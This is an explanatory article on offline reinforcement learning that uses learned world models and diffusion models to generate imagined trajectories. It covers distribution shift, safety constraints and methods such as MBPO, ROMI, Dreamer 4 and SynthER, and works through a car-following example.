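# Learned world models as a source of training data and simulated danger for offline reinforcement learning

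## What are offline data, world models and imagined trajectories?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed record of what earlier drivers, doctors or machines did, and it acts for itself only after training. A world model is a learned simulator, usually a neural network, trained on such a record to predict what follows from an action. It can generate sequences of states and actions that nobody recorded, called imagined trajectories, and an agent can learn from these alongside the real ones. Some can include simulated accidents, which harm nobody.

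### The vocabulary of control

In a car-following task, for example, a controller reads the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed ten times a second. These measurements make up the *state*. The controller then sets the accelerator or the brake, which is its *action*, and a tenth of a second later the car is in a new state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as up to one point for steady progress without harsh braking. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is usually a neural network.

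A controller that looked only at the next reward would drive badly, since pressing on towards a queue pays well until the last moment. What counts is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below one:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Nobody knows the return in advance, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it. The critic takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking a in s and acting well from then on. Its training rests on a simple consistency condition: an action is worth the reward it brings plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next. For each recorded step, the widely used method of Q-learning computes a target, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, writes as

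$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here s' is the next state and a' ranges over the actions available there. The algorithm then moves Q(s, a) towards y, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates. This is called bootstrapping.

### Learning from a fixed record

In ordinary "online" reinforcement learning, the agent keeps acting while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative in which the algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and must find the best policy it can without collecting more. This is appealing in medicine, because hospitals would not let a half-trained policy treat patients, but they do have treatment histories in which the physicians' choices serve as the actions.

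To improve on the people in the record, the new policy must do something they did not do. This causes *distribution shift*, the central difficulty of the field. The new policy takes actions and reaches states that differ from those in the dataset, but the networks have learned only from the dataset.

An example with invented figures shows how the critic goes wrong. A car is travelling at 72 km/h, 40 metres from a stationary queue, and every driver in the data brakes at this point. The critic has many examples of braking and correctly values it at 5. It has no examples of accelerating, but a neural network outputs a number for any input, so suppose it values accelerating at 9, even though accelerating would end in a crash. The target for the previous step uses the highest value, 9. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, that target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The next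 round of updates carries the error back another step.

Guesses that are too high and too low do not cancel out, because taking the maximum discards the low ones. The policy worsens the error because it learns to maximise the critic's output and so drifts towards the unseen actions that the critic overrates, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

Online, the problem largely corrects itself. If the car accelerates and the result is bad, the new experience lowers the estimate. Offline, the policy cannot try the action, so the errors accumulate. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a standard algorithm learned from fixed data on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's actual return rose at first, then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets generally did not prevent this fall, although it resembles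 ordinary overfitting. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), which concerns policies learned from historical process data, finds that the usual techniques for stabilising online learning reduce the overestimate only slightly.

The shift also hurts performance after training, because a policy's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about imitation. Suppose the dataset labels every recorded state with the best possible action, and the policy errs on a fraction ε of such states. The best available upper bound on its mistakes over H steps still grows as εH². If the policy can visit new states and receive labels there, the bound improves to εH. For 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, and an ε of one in ten thousand, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively.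 Real policies often do better than these worst-case bounds, but the gap between the bounds is due entirely to whether the policy can collect labels in new states.

Better *coverage*, meaning a dataset that samples more of the possible states and actions, would fix much of this. Levine and colleagues note that ordinary algorithms can do very well on data from a policy that acted at random, because such a policy tries every action. But the data that would correct the critic are often too dangerous to collect, because that could mean driving at random towards a queue of traffic.

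### What a world model predicts

A world model offers a substitute for the missing trial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define it by what it predicts. In the simplest case, where the agent can observe the full state, their definition amounts to a probability distribution

$$p(s', r, c, d \mid s, a)$$

over the next state s', the reward r, a safety cost c and a termination signal d, given the current state and action. Termination means that the episode ends, for example because the car has crashed. Where the agent cannot observe everything that matters, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, the model works from an internal summary of what the agent has observed and done so far.

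An imagined trajectory, or *rollout*, comes from running the policy and the world model in a loop. The policy picks an action in a starting state, the model predicts the next state, and the policy picks its next action there. Each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors can compound.

World models come in several forms. The simplest are ensembles of small networks that predict measured quantities such as speeds and joint angles. The disagreement between their predictions gives an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Latent models compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. Video generators predict the images themselves, although Wang and colleagues warn that a plausible image may be physically wrong. Language models can also serve as world models by making predictions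 in text, such as what a web page will show after a software agent clicks a button.

None of them eliminates distribution shift, since the model learns from the same record as the critic. In one respect, a model makes the problem worse. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* observes that a critic trained only on recorded data encounters unfamiliar actions but never unfamiliar states. A critic trained on imagined trajectories can encounter both, because the model predicts the states. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can retain biases from imagined experience even if it never uses the model again. Those biases may then affect how the policy drives on the road.

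### Costs, constraints and states that are already lost

Reward alone describes an accident poorly, because enough progress on other days can outweigh a crash. Researchers therefore often add a separate signal, the *cost*, which might be 1 when the car touches another vehicle and 0 otherwise. A *safety constraint* is a condition that the policy must respect whatever the reward. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes this condition as a function h of the state, with h(x) ≤ 0 when the state x satisfies the constraint. For the car, h could be the smallest permitted gap minus the actual gap. A state with h(x) > 0 is *unsafe*.

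Some states violate no constraint themselves, but no action available from them can prevent a later violation. These states are *infeasible*. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a stationary queue, it hasn't hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the queue at about 45 km/h just under a second later.

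Yang and colleagues simulate an emergency-braking task of this kind. A controller that planned only five steps ahead kept driving until, by the fourth step, even its hardest braking could not prevent a violation of the safety constraint. Longer planning removed the problem. A learned policy also failed after 50 training steps but stayed within the constraint after 10,000. In both failures, the decisive mistake came earlier, in a state that looked harmless, so a record that marks only the moment of collision will not show where the mistake occurred.

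Researchers measure future danger in more than one way. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the expected sum of future costs and requires it to stay below a limit. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the worst violation anywhere along the future trajectory and requires it to stay at or below zero. Unlike the limit on the worst violation, a limit on expected cost can allow a rare crash if enough other trajectories are free of violations. Maximising reward under either limit is a constrained optimisation problem.

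### More data, or safe experience of danger

Researchers build world models to get more data and so train a better policy, and to train the policy on dangerous situations without causing real harm. They do not always distinguish between these two purposes.

The first purpose is the older one. A classic example is Dyna, an architecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that learns a model while it acts and practises on that model between real steps. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a paper for the 1990 NIPS conference, Sutton tested Dyna on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, comparing systems that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. Without imagined steps, the system learned only one more step of the route on each early trip through the maze. With 100, it generally found and followed the shortest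 path by its fourth trip.

Sutton also let one version of Dyna imagine actions that it had never tried. The starting model assumed that these actions produced no reward and no movement, which was often false. This did little harm because the system kept acting in the real maze, and the results corrected the model. The abstract of his 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, accepts that learned models are often incorrect. Offline reinforcement learning keeps Dyna's imagined steps but not the real steps that corrected the model.

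The second purpose appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems by Amodei and colleagues. Exploration means taking actions with poorly understood consequences, which can destroy the agent outside a video game. A robot helicopter that explores freely, for example, may fly into the ground. The survey proposes "simulated exploration", in which an agent learns about danger in a simulator and then acts more conservatively in the real world. It adds that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly, and that it remains an open problem how to update a policy safely from simulated trajectories that misrepresent its consequences. Both problems are more serious for a learned simulator, because a world model has to infer the physics of an unrecorded crash from data, whereas engineers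 who write a simulator by hand can include it directly.

Two years later, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) served both purposes in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They used these episodes to train a latent model to predict the next state and whether the player dies. A small controller then learned to dodge fireballs by training only inside the model. In the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average. Random play averaged about 210, and the task counts as solved at 750.

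This demonstrates that a policy can learn about danger from imagined trajectories, but the setting was favorable. An episode could last 2,100 steps and random players survived a tenth of that, so the recorded data must have included many deaths. Crashes are much rarer in records of human driving.

In the same experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the model put into its predictions. At the lowest setting, the imagined monsters never fired, and the controller survived for 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, no better than random play. At a setting that made the imagined game harder than the real one, the controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The scores varied widely between episodes and come from a single game, so they are weak evidence about robots or cars. They do suggest that a controller can learn better from a model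 that exaggerates danger than from one that leaves it out.

A model used to generate more data needs to be right about common situations and the places a good policy is likely to visit. Rare events hardly affect the average return. Suppose one recorded trip in 100,000 ends in a collision. A model that never predicts a collision is right about the other 99,999, and a policy trained on it may well earn a higher average reward than the drivers did, but the policy can't learn about danger from it.

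The two purposes also differ in what information the model must keep. Wang and colleagues distinguish information that is sufficient for the task from information that is sufficient for safety, because two histories may lead to the same reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. When the road ahead is clear, for example, a car receives the same reward on wet and dry tarmac, so a reward objective does little to make the model represent the difference. But if rain halves the braking force, the stopping distance from 72 km/h grows from 25 metres to 50. At that speed, a car 40 metres from a queue can stop in time on a dry road but is already in an infeasible state on a wet one.

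The two purposes also call for different handling of uncertainty. A designer who only wants more data can sensibly keep rollouts short, stay close to the record and discard predictions on which the ensemble disagrees. But where accidents are rare in the record, they lie where the ensemble disagrees most, so this filter will remove many of the imagined accidents along with the unrealistic predictions.

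## How does a world model turn a fixed dataset into new training data?

Most methods use some version of Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). They designed it for online learning, but offline methods follow nearly the same steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the recorded transitions to predict the next state and the reward.
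2. Draw a start state at random from the dataset.
3. Run the current policy in the model from there for k steps.
4. Label each imagined step with its predicted reward, and mark whether the episode has ended.
5. Store the imagined transitions separately from the real ones.
6. Update the critic and the policy on batches that mix the two.
7. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

Steps 2 and 3 produce a short trajectory called a *branched rollout* because it branches off from a recorded state. Online MBPO also collects new real data between rounds, but offline, the real data stay fixed and only the imagined data change as the policy improves.

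Each network in the ensemble trains on a different resample of the data and outputs a mean and a spread, which lets it represent noise in the environment. At every imagined step, the algorithm picks one network at random to make the prediction, so the policy cannot rely on any single network's mistakes.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the dataset is used both to train the model and to provide starting states for its rollouts. A gap in the data therefore affects both. For example, if few drivers in the dataset came close to a collision, the model will predict near-collisions poorly, and few rollouts will start from them.

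### One batch in numbers

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, a critical re-examination of MBPO, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) used batches of 256 transitions, 5% of them real, or about 13 real transitions and 243 imagined ones. This ratio is within the usual range given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which is roughly 5 to 20 times as much imagined data as real data once the model is good enough to trust. The real transitions, according to the same source, help guard against the model's bias.

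Suppose one of the 243 starts with the car from the earlier example, travelling at 72 km/h and 40 metres from a stationary queue, and the policy accelerates at 2 m/s². An accurate model predicts that a tenth of a second later the car is travelling slightly faster and the gap is 38 metres. The critic now has an example of accelerating, which the record could not provide. However, its target for this step still includes its own estimate of the next state's value, which may be as wrong as before.

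A longer branch would help only if it were long enough to include the collision. After five steps of accelerating, the gap is just under 30 metres and the car needs about 28 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the queue. One step later the state is infeasible because the car can no longer stop in time, but it doesn't hit the queue until the nineteenth step. A five-step branch from the same starting state therefore contains no accident, and the critic can learn of the danger only if another branch starts closer to the queue at speed.

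If a rollout reaches the collision, the termination label makes the algorithm drop the future term from the critic's target, so nothing after the crash counts. Without the label, the imagined car could pass through the queue and keep collecting reward on the other side.

### Why short branches beat long rollouts

Janner and colleagues bounded how far a new policy's return in the model can differ from its return in reality. The bound depends on the model's error and on how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. They measured both as differences between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

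When rollouts run entirely in the model, the possible gap grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 per step and both errors at just 0.01, the formula allows a gap of 598. This exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the formula provides no useful guarantee.

Branching improves matters. After collecting terms, their bound for branches of k steps is

$$\eta \ge \eta_{\text{branch}} - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

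Here η is the true return, η_branch is the return under the branching scheme, r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is the shift in the policy, and ε_m is the model's error on the states and actions of the *new* policy. As k grows, the first term shrinks because longer branches include more of the new policy's behavior, while the second term grows because every extra step adds model error.

An imagined step is therefore worth taking as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m, so the first step helps only if the model's error is smaller than the policy's shift. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, but only 11 if it is 0.09.

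Nobody can measure ε_m directly without trying the new policy. Janner and colleagues first assumed a worst case, in which the model's error rises from its value on the recorded data by twice the policy shift. Under that assumption the model's error always exceeds the shift, and the best number of imagined steps is zero. They then trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had more data. They used this result to justify short branches.

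The justification is weaker offline. In online MBPO, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the last round of data collection, and fresh data keep it small. Offline, it measures how far the policy is from the one that collected the dataset, and it can keep growing throughout training.

The experiments, all online, agree with the analysis. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step branches kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps trained a worse policy even though the model was still accurate enough at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a model, did after 3 million. On Hopper, SAC still lagged behind MBPO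 when given as many updates per real step, so the imagined data accounted for some of MBPO's advantage.

A branch can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirms that branching greatly reduces the error in the return, but shows that a policy trained only on the rewards along extremely short branches does not take later rewards into account. MBPO avoids this by using the critic to estimate the return after the branch ends. That estimate must then be accurate for a state that may not appear in the dataset.

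To look further ahead, *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains the model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once. With chunks of five actions, a 100-step rollout feeds the model's output back into it about 20 times instead of 100. The method runs rollouts of more than 100 environment steps and adds up the predicted rewards to improve the critic's targets. Trained on datasets on the scale of 100 million, it achieved state-of-the-art results on difficult simulated robot manipulation tasks. *MAC-v2* (2026) extends the approach to camera images. The limit is therefore on how many times predictions feed into further predictions, rather than on how much time a rollout covers. However, the policy has to commit to each chunk in advance, which is a drawback in traffic, where half a second is a long time to follow fixed actions.

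### Imagining backwards

A forward rollout starts in the dataset but may end outside it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ROMI, which generates rollouts backwards so that they end in recorded states. ROMI learns a model that predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. A second network proposes varied actions that could have led to the current state. ROMI starts from a recorded state and uses both to work backwards for several steps. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on the real and imagined transitions together.

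They illustrate this with a U-shaped maze whose dataset contains no trajectory that touches a wall, so the model is trained without any evidence that walls exist. A forward rollout can pass through a wall to the goal, and the policy then learns to drive into the wall. A backward rollout can also cross a wall by mistake, but it must end at a state the agent has visited.

On some tasks, reverse rollouts do much better than forward ones. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, ROMI scored 139.5 on the U-shaped maze with a reward only at the goal. The same method with forward rollouts scored 8.1, while the underlying algorithm without any imagined data scored 41.1. Reverse rollouts scored higher than forward ones on 9 of 12 maze tasks. They scored lower on one medium-sized maze, where fewer obstacles lie between the start and the goal, and on the two simplest mazes for a four-legged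 robot. Across 24 tasks, ROMI was best or comparable to the best on 16. All of these figures are averages over three training runs.

ROMI only generates new ways of reaching recorded states, so it needs a dataset that already contains good outcomes. This also limits its use for teaching danger, because its backward paths can end in a crash only if the data contains one. From a single recorded collision, it could in principle generate many different paths to that collision.

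### Imagination in a latent space: Dreamer 4

Mazes and simulated robots have at most a few dozen measured variables. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the idea to the video game Minecraft, where the agent sees only the screen and acts with mouse and keyboard. The system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training.

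Training has three phases. First, a latent world model learns from the recorded video and actions. Next, the system learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron. Finally, it generates rollouts from recorded contexts and uses them to improve the policy. A critic estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started from.

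In the second phase, half of the training sequences were a plain sample of the recorded play, and half were stretches in which a player completed one of the tasks. The policy imitated only the successful stretches, but Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions only on the plain sample to avoid optimistic generations. This matters for safety because a model that mostly sees attempts succeed will tend to predict success.

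The test was to obtain a diamond within 60 minutes, starting with nothing in a random world. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes and made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, in 29%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made one in 11%.

Some of that difference comes from the better imitation policy Dreamer 4 started with. Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with that starting policy and found that imagined practice consistently raised success rates and shortened the time to each milestone. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds in every training run but needed up to 100 million steps in the real game.

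Dreamer 4 is good evidence that imagined trajectories can improve a policy on a long, visually complex task without new real data. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the policy was rewarded for obtaining items, without a safety constraint. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change over time.

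### How much of the gain comes from the world model?

If a policy improves after training on imagined data, the world model's predictions may not have caused the improvement. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo, 2026) reports a control experiment that tests whether they did. Its method, CGSE, works on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images. It starts from an offline policy, a critic and a latent world model, and keeps the critic and the world model fixed.

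In each round, the policy proposes 32 actions for a state, each a chunk of five movements. CGSE shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises the critic's score, tests it in the world model for two steps, and keeps the action whose predicted consequences the critic rates highest. CGSE adds that action and a single predicted next state to the dataset, and the policy learns to imitate the mixture of real and generated actions. The next round continues from the predicted state, returning to a recorded state after at most 40 steps. By the end, 71.4% of the dataset is generated.

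| Training (success rate, %) | cube-single | scene | puzzle-3x3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data only | 84.0 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Generated data, no choice by the critic | 80.4 | 9.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 |
| Generated data, critic picks from 32 actions | 86.3 | 13.2 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Generated data, five-step action search | 88.9 | 18.7 | 46.4 | 51.3 |
| CGSE | 90.7 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 51.6 |

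The average rises by 3.4 points, which de Freitas and colleagues report as a 7.1% relative improvement. Nearly all of the convincing gain is on cube-single, since the gains on the other two tasks are smaller than the variation between baseline runs. Generated data made the policy worse on all three tasks when the critic was not used, so more data is not useful in itself.

The control used the same critic to improve actions in recorded states, but without using the world model. On cube-single it reached 89.3%, against 90.9% for full CGSE from the same starting point. The 95% interval for the difference, −2.1 to 5.6 points, includes zero. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the critic, and the experiment does not show that the world model adds anything. This is less surprising given that the policy imitates actions and never learns directly from the predicted next state, so the model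 can only affect which actions CGSE picks and which states it visits.

When the critic also learned from the generated data, as it does in MBPO, success fell to 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. That comparison also changed the rewards, the next states and the conditions for updating the policy, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. The result is still consistent with the concern that a critic that bootstraps from imagined states will amplify their errors.

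De Freitas and colleagues also measured how quickly the prediction error grows. The average distance between the predicted and true latent states was 1.77 after 1 frame, 3.40 after 5, 6.10 after 10, 11.80 after 25 and 16.54 after 50. Two different states in the data are about 7.4 apart on average, so by 25 frames the prediction was further from the true state than a typical unrelated state would be. These errors seem to justify their decision to store only single model steps, each covering five frames.

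### When imagined data do not help

CGSE did no harm on average, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found cases where MBPO did much worse than plain SAC. They compared the two methods on simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which run on the same physics engine. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned them easily. Aligned Latent Models, another method that trains on imagined data, showed the same pattern.

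Long rollouts cannot explain this, because these experiments used one-step branches. Tuning 174 combinations of settings over 441 runs on two of the tasks produced no consistent improvement. On one task, in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a small share of imagined data severely reduced the return.

In their most informative experiment, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every imagined transition was correct. This fixed some of the failures, but on four of the six tasks tested, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They do not conclude that the whole approach fails, and they note that Dreamer, an earlier method, does very well on the DeepMind tasks.

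A year later, the same two researchers, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, partly explained the failures in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025). They traced them to two faults in how MBPO trains its model. First, the model learns to predict the next state and the reward together, and on the DeepMind tasks the reward is so small relative to the state variables that it has little influence on training. Predicted rewards collapse towards zero. In a batch of 256, the 243 imagined transitions then outweigh the 13 real ones, and the critic learns to assign low values to everything the policy does. Second, the model predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions much noisier on the task they examined.

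With the two targets rescaled separately and the next state predicted directly, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed. Neither change was enough alone. The faults that these changes fixed cannot explain the earlier result with the perfect model, which had neither of them.

The first fault is also a risk for anyone who adds a safety cost to the model's outputs, because larger quantities could obscure the cost in the same way. Filtering out uncertain predictions would not necessarily reveal the problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods that filter predictions this way, including the one from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, and without the repairs both remained at the level of a random policy on the standing task.

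The repaired method still failed on two tasks, both involving a hopping robot with a contact sensor in its foot. The sensor's reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's bell-shaped predictions fit such jumps badly. Removing the sensor let the method match SAC on one of the two tasks. Collisions between cars pose a similar problem, since a prediction halfway between touching and not touching describes neither outcome.

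## What changes when a diffusion model generates the trajectories?

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into data in many small steps. *CODA* (2026), which applies them to several agents learning together, notes that they can sample from distributions with more than one peak. This means they aren't limited to the bell-shaped predictions that fit collisions badly. If the record includes both collisions and near misses, a diffusion model can generate some segments with contact and some without. It can also generate a whole segment of a trajectory at once, while MBPO's branched rollouts go one step at a time.

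### From noise to a trajectory

Take 32 steps from the car-following record. Each step has three measurements and one action, so the segment is an array of 32 × 4 = 128 numbers. Training starts by spoiling this array with noise:

$$\tau_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here τ₀ is the recorded segment, ε is an array of random draws from a bell curve, and k is the noise level. As k rises, ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until almost nothing of the recording remains. Suppose one gap in the segment has the value 1.2 after rescaling, its random draw is −0.4, and ᾱ_k is 0.25. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about 0.25.

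A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy array and the noise level. The numbers in a real segment constrain each other, since the gap must shrink whenever the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. The network can use these constraints to estimate how much of each value is noise, and it learns the dynamics by doing so.

To generate a new segment, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each noise level, the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes part of it. Many different segments could have produced the same very noisy array, and the network's best prediction is an average over them, so removing all the noise at once would produce that average. Small steps let the sample converge gradually on one segment.

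### Guidance towards a condition

The predicted noise also gives a direction. With its sign reversed and suitably scaled, it estimates the gradient of the log-probability of the array, which is the direction in which to change the 128 numbers to make the segment more probable. To generate segments that meet a condition y, such as a high return, the sampler adds a second gradient:

$$g = \nabla_{\tau_k} \log p(\tau_k) + w\,\nabla_{\tau_k} \log p(y \mid \tau_k)$$

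The first term comes from the diffusion model and moves the sample towards segments like those in the record. The second comes from a predictor that estimates how likely the condition y is, given the noisy segment, and moves the sample towards segments that meet it, with a strength set by the weight w. When w = 1, the sum is exactly the gradient for segments that satisfy y, by Bayes' rule, because the overall probability of y does not depend on τ_k and drops out.

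A common variant, classifier-free guidance, needs no separate predictor. The network is trained without the condition part of the time, so it can predict the noise with or without it. The difference between the two predictions replaces the second term.

Neither term checks the physics. With a large w, a car can reach the required return by braking harder than any real car could.

### More of the same data

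The simplest use of diffusion is to copy the dataset. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball et al., 2023) introduced SynthER, which generates single transitions unconditionally and does not link them into trajectories. Sampling takes 128 denoising steps.

Lu and colleagues trained three standard offline algorithms only on 5 million transitions generated by SynthER, their diffusion model. The original data came from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, and the scores are on the same scale as ROMI's. On the simulated running and hopping tasks, the three algorithms averaged 60.0, 63.7 and 92.6 on the generated data, compared with 59.0, 62.1 and 92.9 on the original data, so the generated data could replace the original on these tasks. SynthER was more useful when data were scarce. Starting from only 3% of one dataset for a simulated walker, it came close to the score that the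 full dataset gave.

A diffusion model that faithfully reproduces its training data also keeps events in the same proportions. If a million recorded transitions contain 10 collisions, 5 million generated ones will contain about 50, all based on what the model learned from those 10.

### A whole segment at once

*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used diffusion to predict further ahead. Its model, DWM, takes a state, an action and a target return, and generates the future states and rewards together. It predicts H steps in one call, though that call involves several denoising passes, while a one-step model needs H calls. The network revises all the states jointly as the noise falls, so an error in the tenth state never becomes the starting point for the eleventh.

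The critic's target then uses H generated rewards before it falls back on the critic's own estimate:

$$y = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r_{t+h} + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_{t+H}, \pi(\hat s_{t+H}))$$

The hats mark generated values and π is the current policy. On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, algorithms that used DWM scored 44% higher than those that used a one-step model, and their performance did not deteriorate even at a horizon of 31 steps. They also scored 37.5% higher than a version built on a Transformer, which generates its predictions piece by piece. However, they only matched or slightly beat the same kinds of algorithm without a world model. DWM removed most of the harm caused by long rollouts, but it offered little improvement over learning from the recorded data alone.

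Trajectories generated by a diffusion model are less closely tied to the policy being trained. In the car example, a 31-step segment is long enough to include the collision that a five-step branch missed. But DWM starts each segment from a recorded state and action, and the later behaviour also follows the recorded data. Since every driver in that example brakes, the segments never show a car accelerating towards the queue. Setting a high target return may also bias the segments towards lucky futures, such as those in which the queue moves off just in time.

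### Keeping up with the current policy

Unlike a step-by-step rollout, a diffusion model trained on the record keeps generating the record's actions, however much the policy changes. Policy-guided diffusion, a 2024 method, corrects this during sampling. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the method trains an unconditioned model on the offline dataset and uses the policy as the guide. At each denoising step, it shifts the generated actions in the direction that makes them more probable under the current policy. The second term of the guidance formula becomes

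$$w \sum_t \nabla_{a_t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The resulting trajectories lie between the recorded behaviour and the new policy's, depending on w. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods work only for continuous actions, because they rely on small shifts. A gradient can adjust a steering angle slightly, but not the choice between two buttons.

The alternative is to let the policy choose at every step, which is slow because the policy needs a finished observation before it can act, and each observation takes several passes through a large network. Horizon Imagination shortens the wait by denoising several future observations in parallel, with the near ones ahead of the far ones. The policy picks its actions from observations that are still noisy and revises those actions as denoising continues.

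A policy that samples its actions would pick a different one at almost every pass, and each change would disturb the observations that follow. Cohen and colleagues therefore draw the random numbers once for each imagined step and reuse them across passes, so an action changes only if the policy's probabilities change. Without this fix, returns fell substantially.

The tests covered four Atari games and four tasks in Craftium, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The method used 16 denoising passes for 32 observations and matched a baseline that handled observations one at a time, with one pass each. Training on Atari took about 19 hours instead of 27. All the agents kept collecting real data, so the results do not show how the method behaves with a fixed dataset.

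More denoising generally made the generated video look more realistic, but it sometimes made the video less faithful to what had happened in the game. This side result matters for simulated danger.

### Asking for better trajectories than the record holds

Other methods try to improve on mediocre data by conditioning what the model generates. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2024) introduced GODA, which generates transitions conditioned on a goal. The goal combines the reward still to come in the trajectory with the current time step. GODA can take its goals from the trajectories with the highest returns, take them from the highest remaining rewards at each time step, or choose them at random.

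It then raises the goals beyond anything in the data. With a scaling factor of 1.1, a goal of 100 becomes 110 and a goal of −55 becomes −50. Huang and colleagues scale the goals rather than add a constant because adding the same amount at every step would be equivalent to raising only the final reward. They report better results than earlier augmentation methods on D4RL and traffic signal control. But the network will produce a transition for any goal, even one that no driver or signal controller could achieve.

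DiffStitch, another 2024 method, generates the missing link between a poor trajectory and a good one, so that the policy can learn to get from one to the other. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies stitching to sequences of medical treatment. The generated link has to be physically possible. No such link leads back to safe driving from an infeasible state, such as travelling at 72 km/h 15 metres from a stationary queue, and generating one would teach the policy that it can recover when it can't.

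### Filtering what comes out

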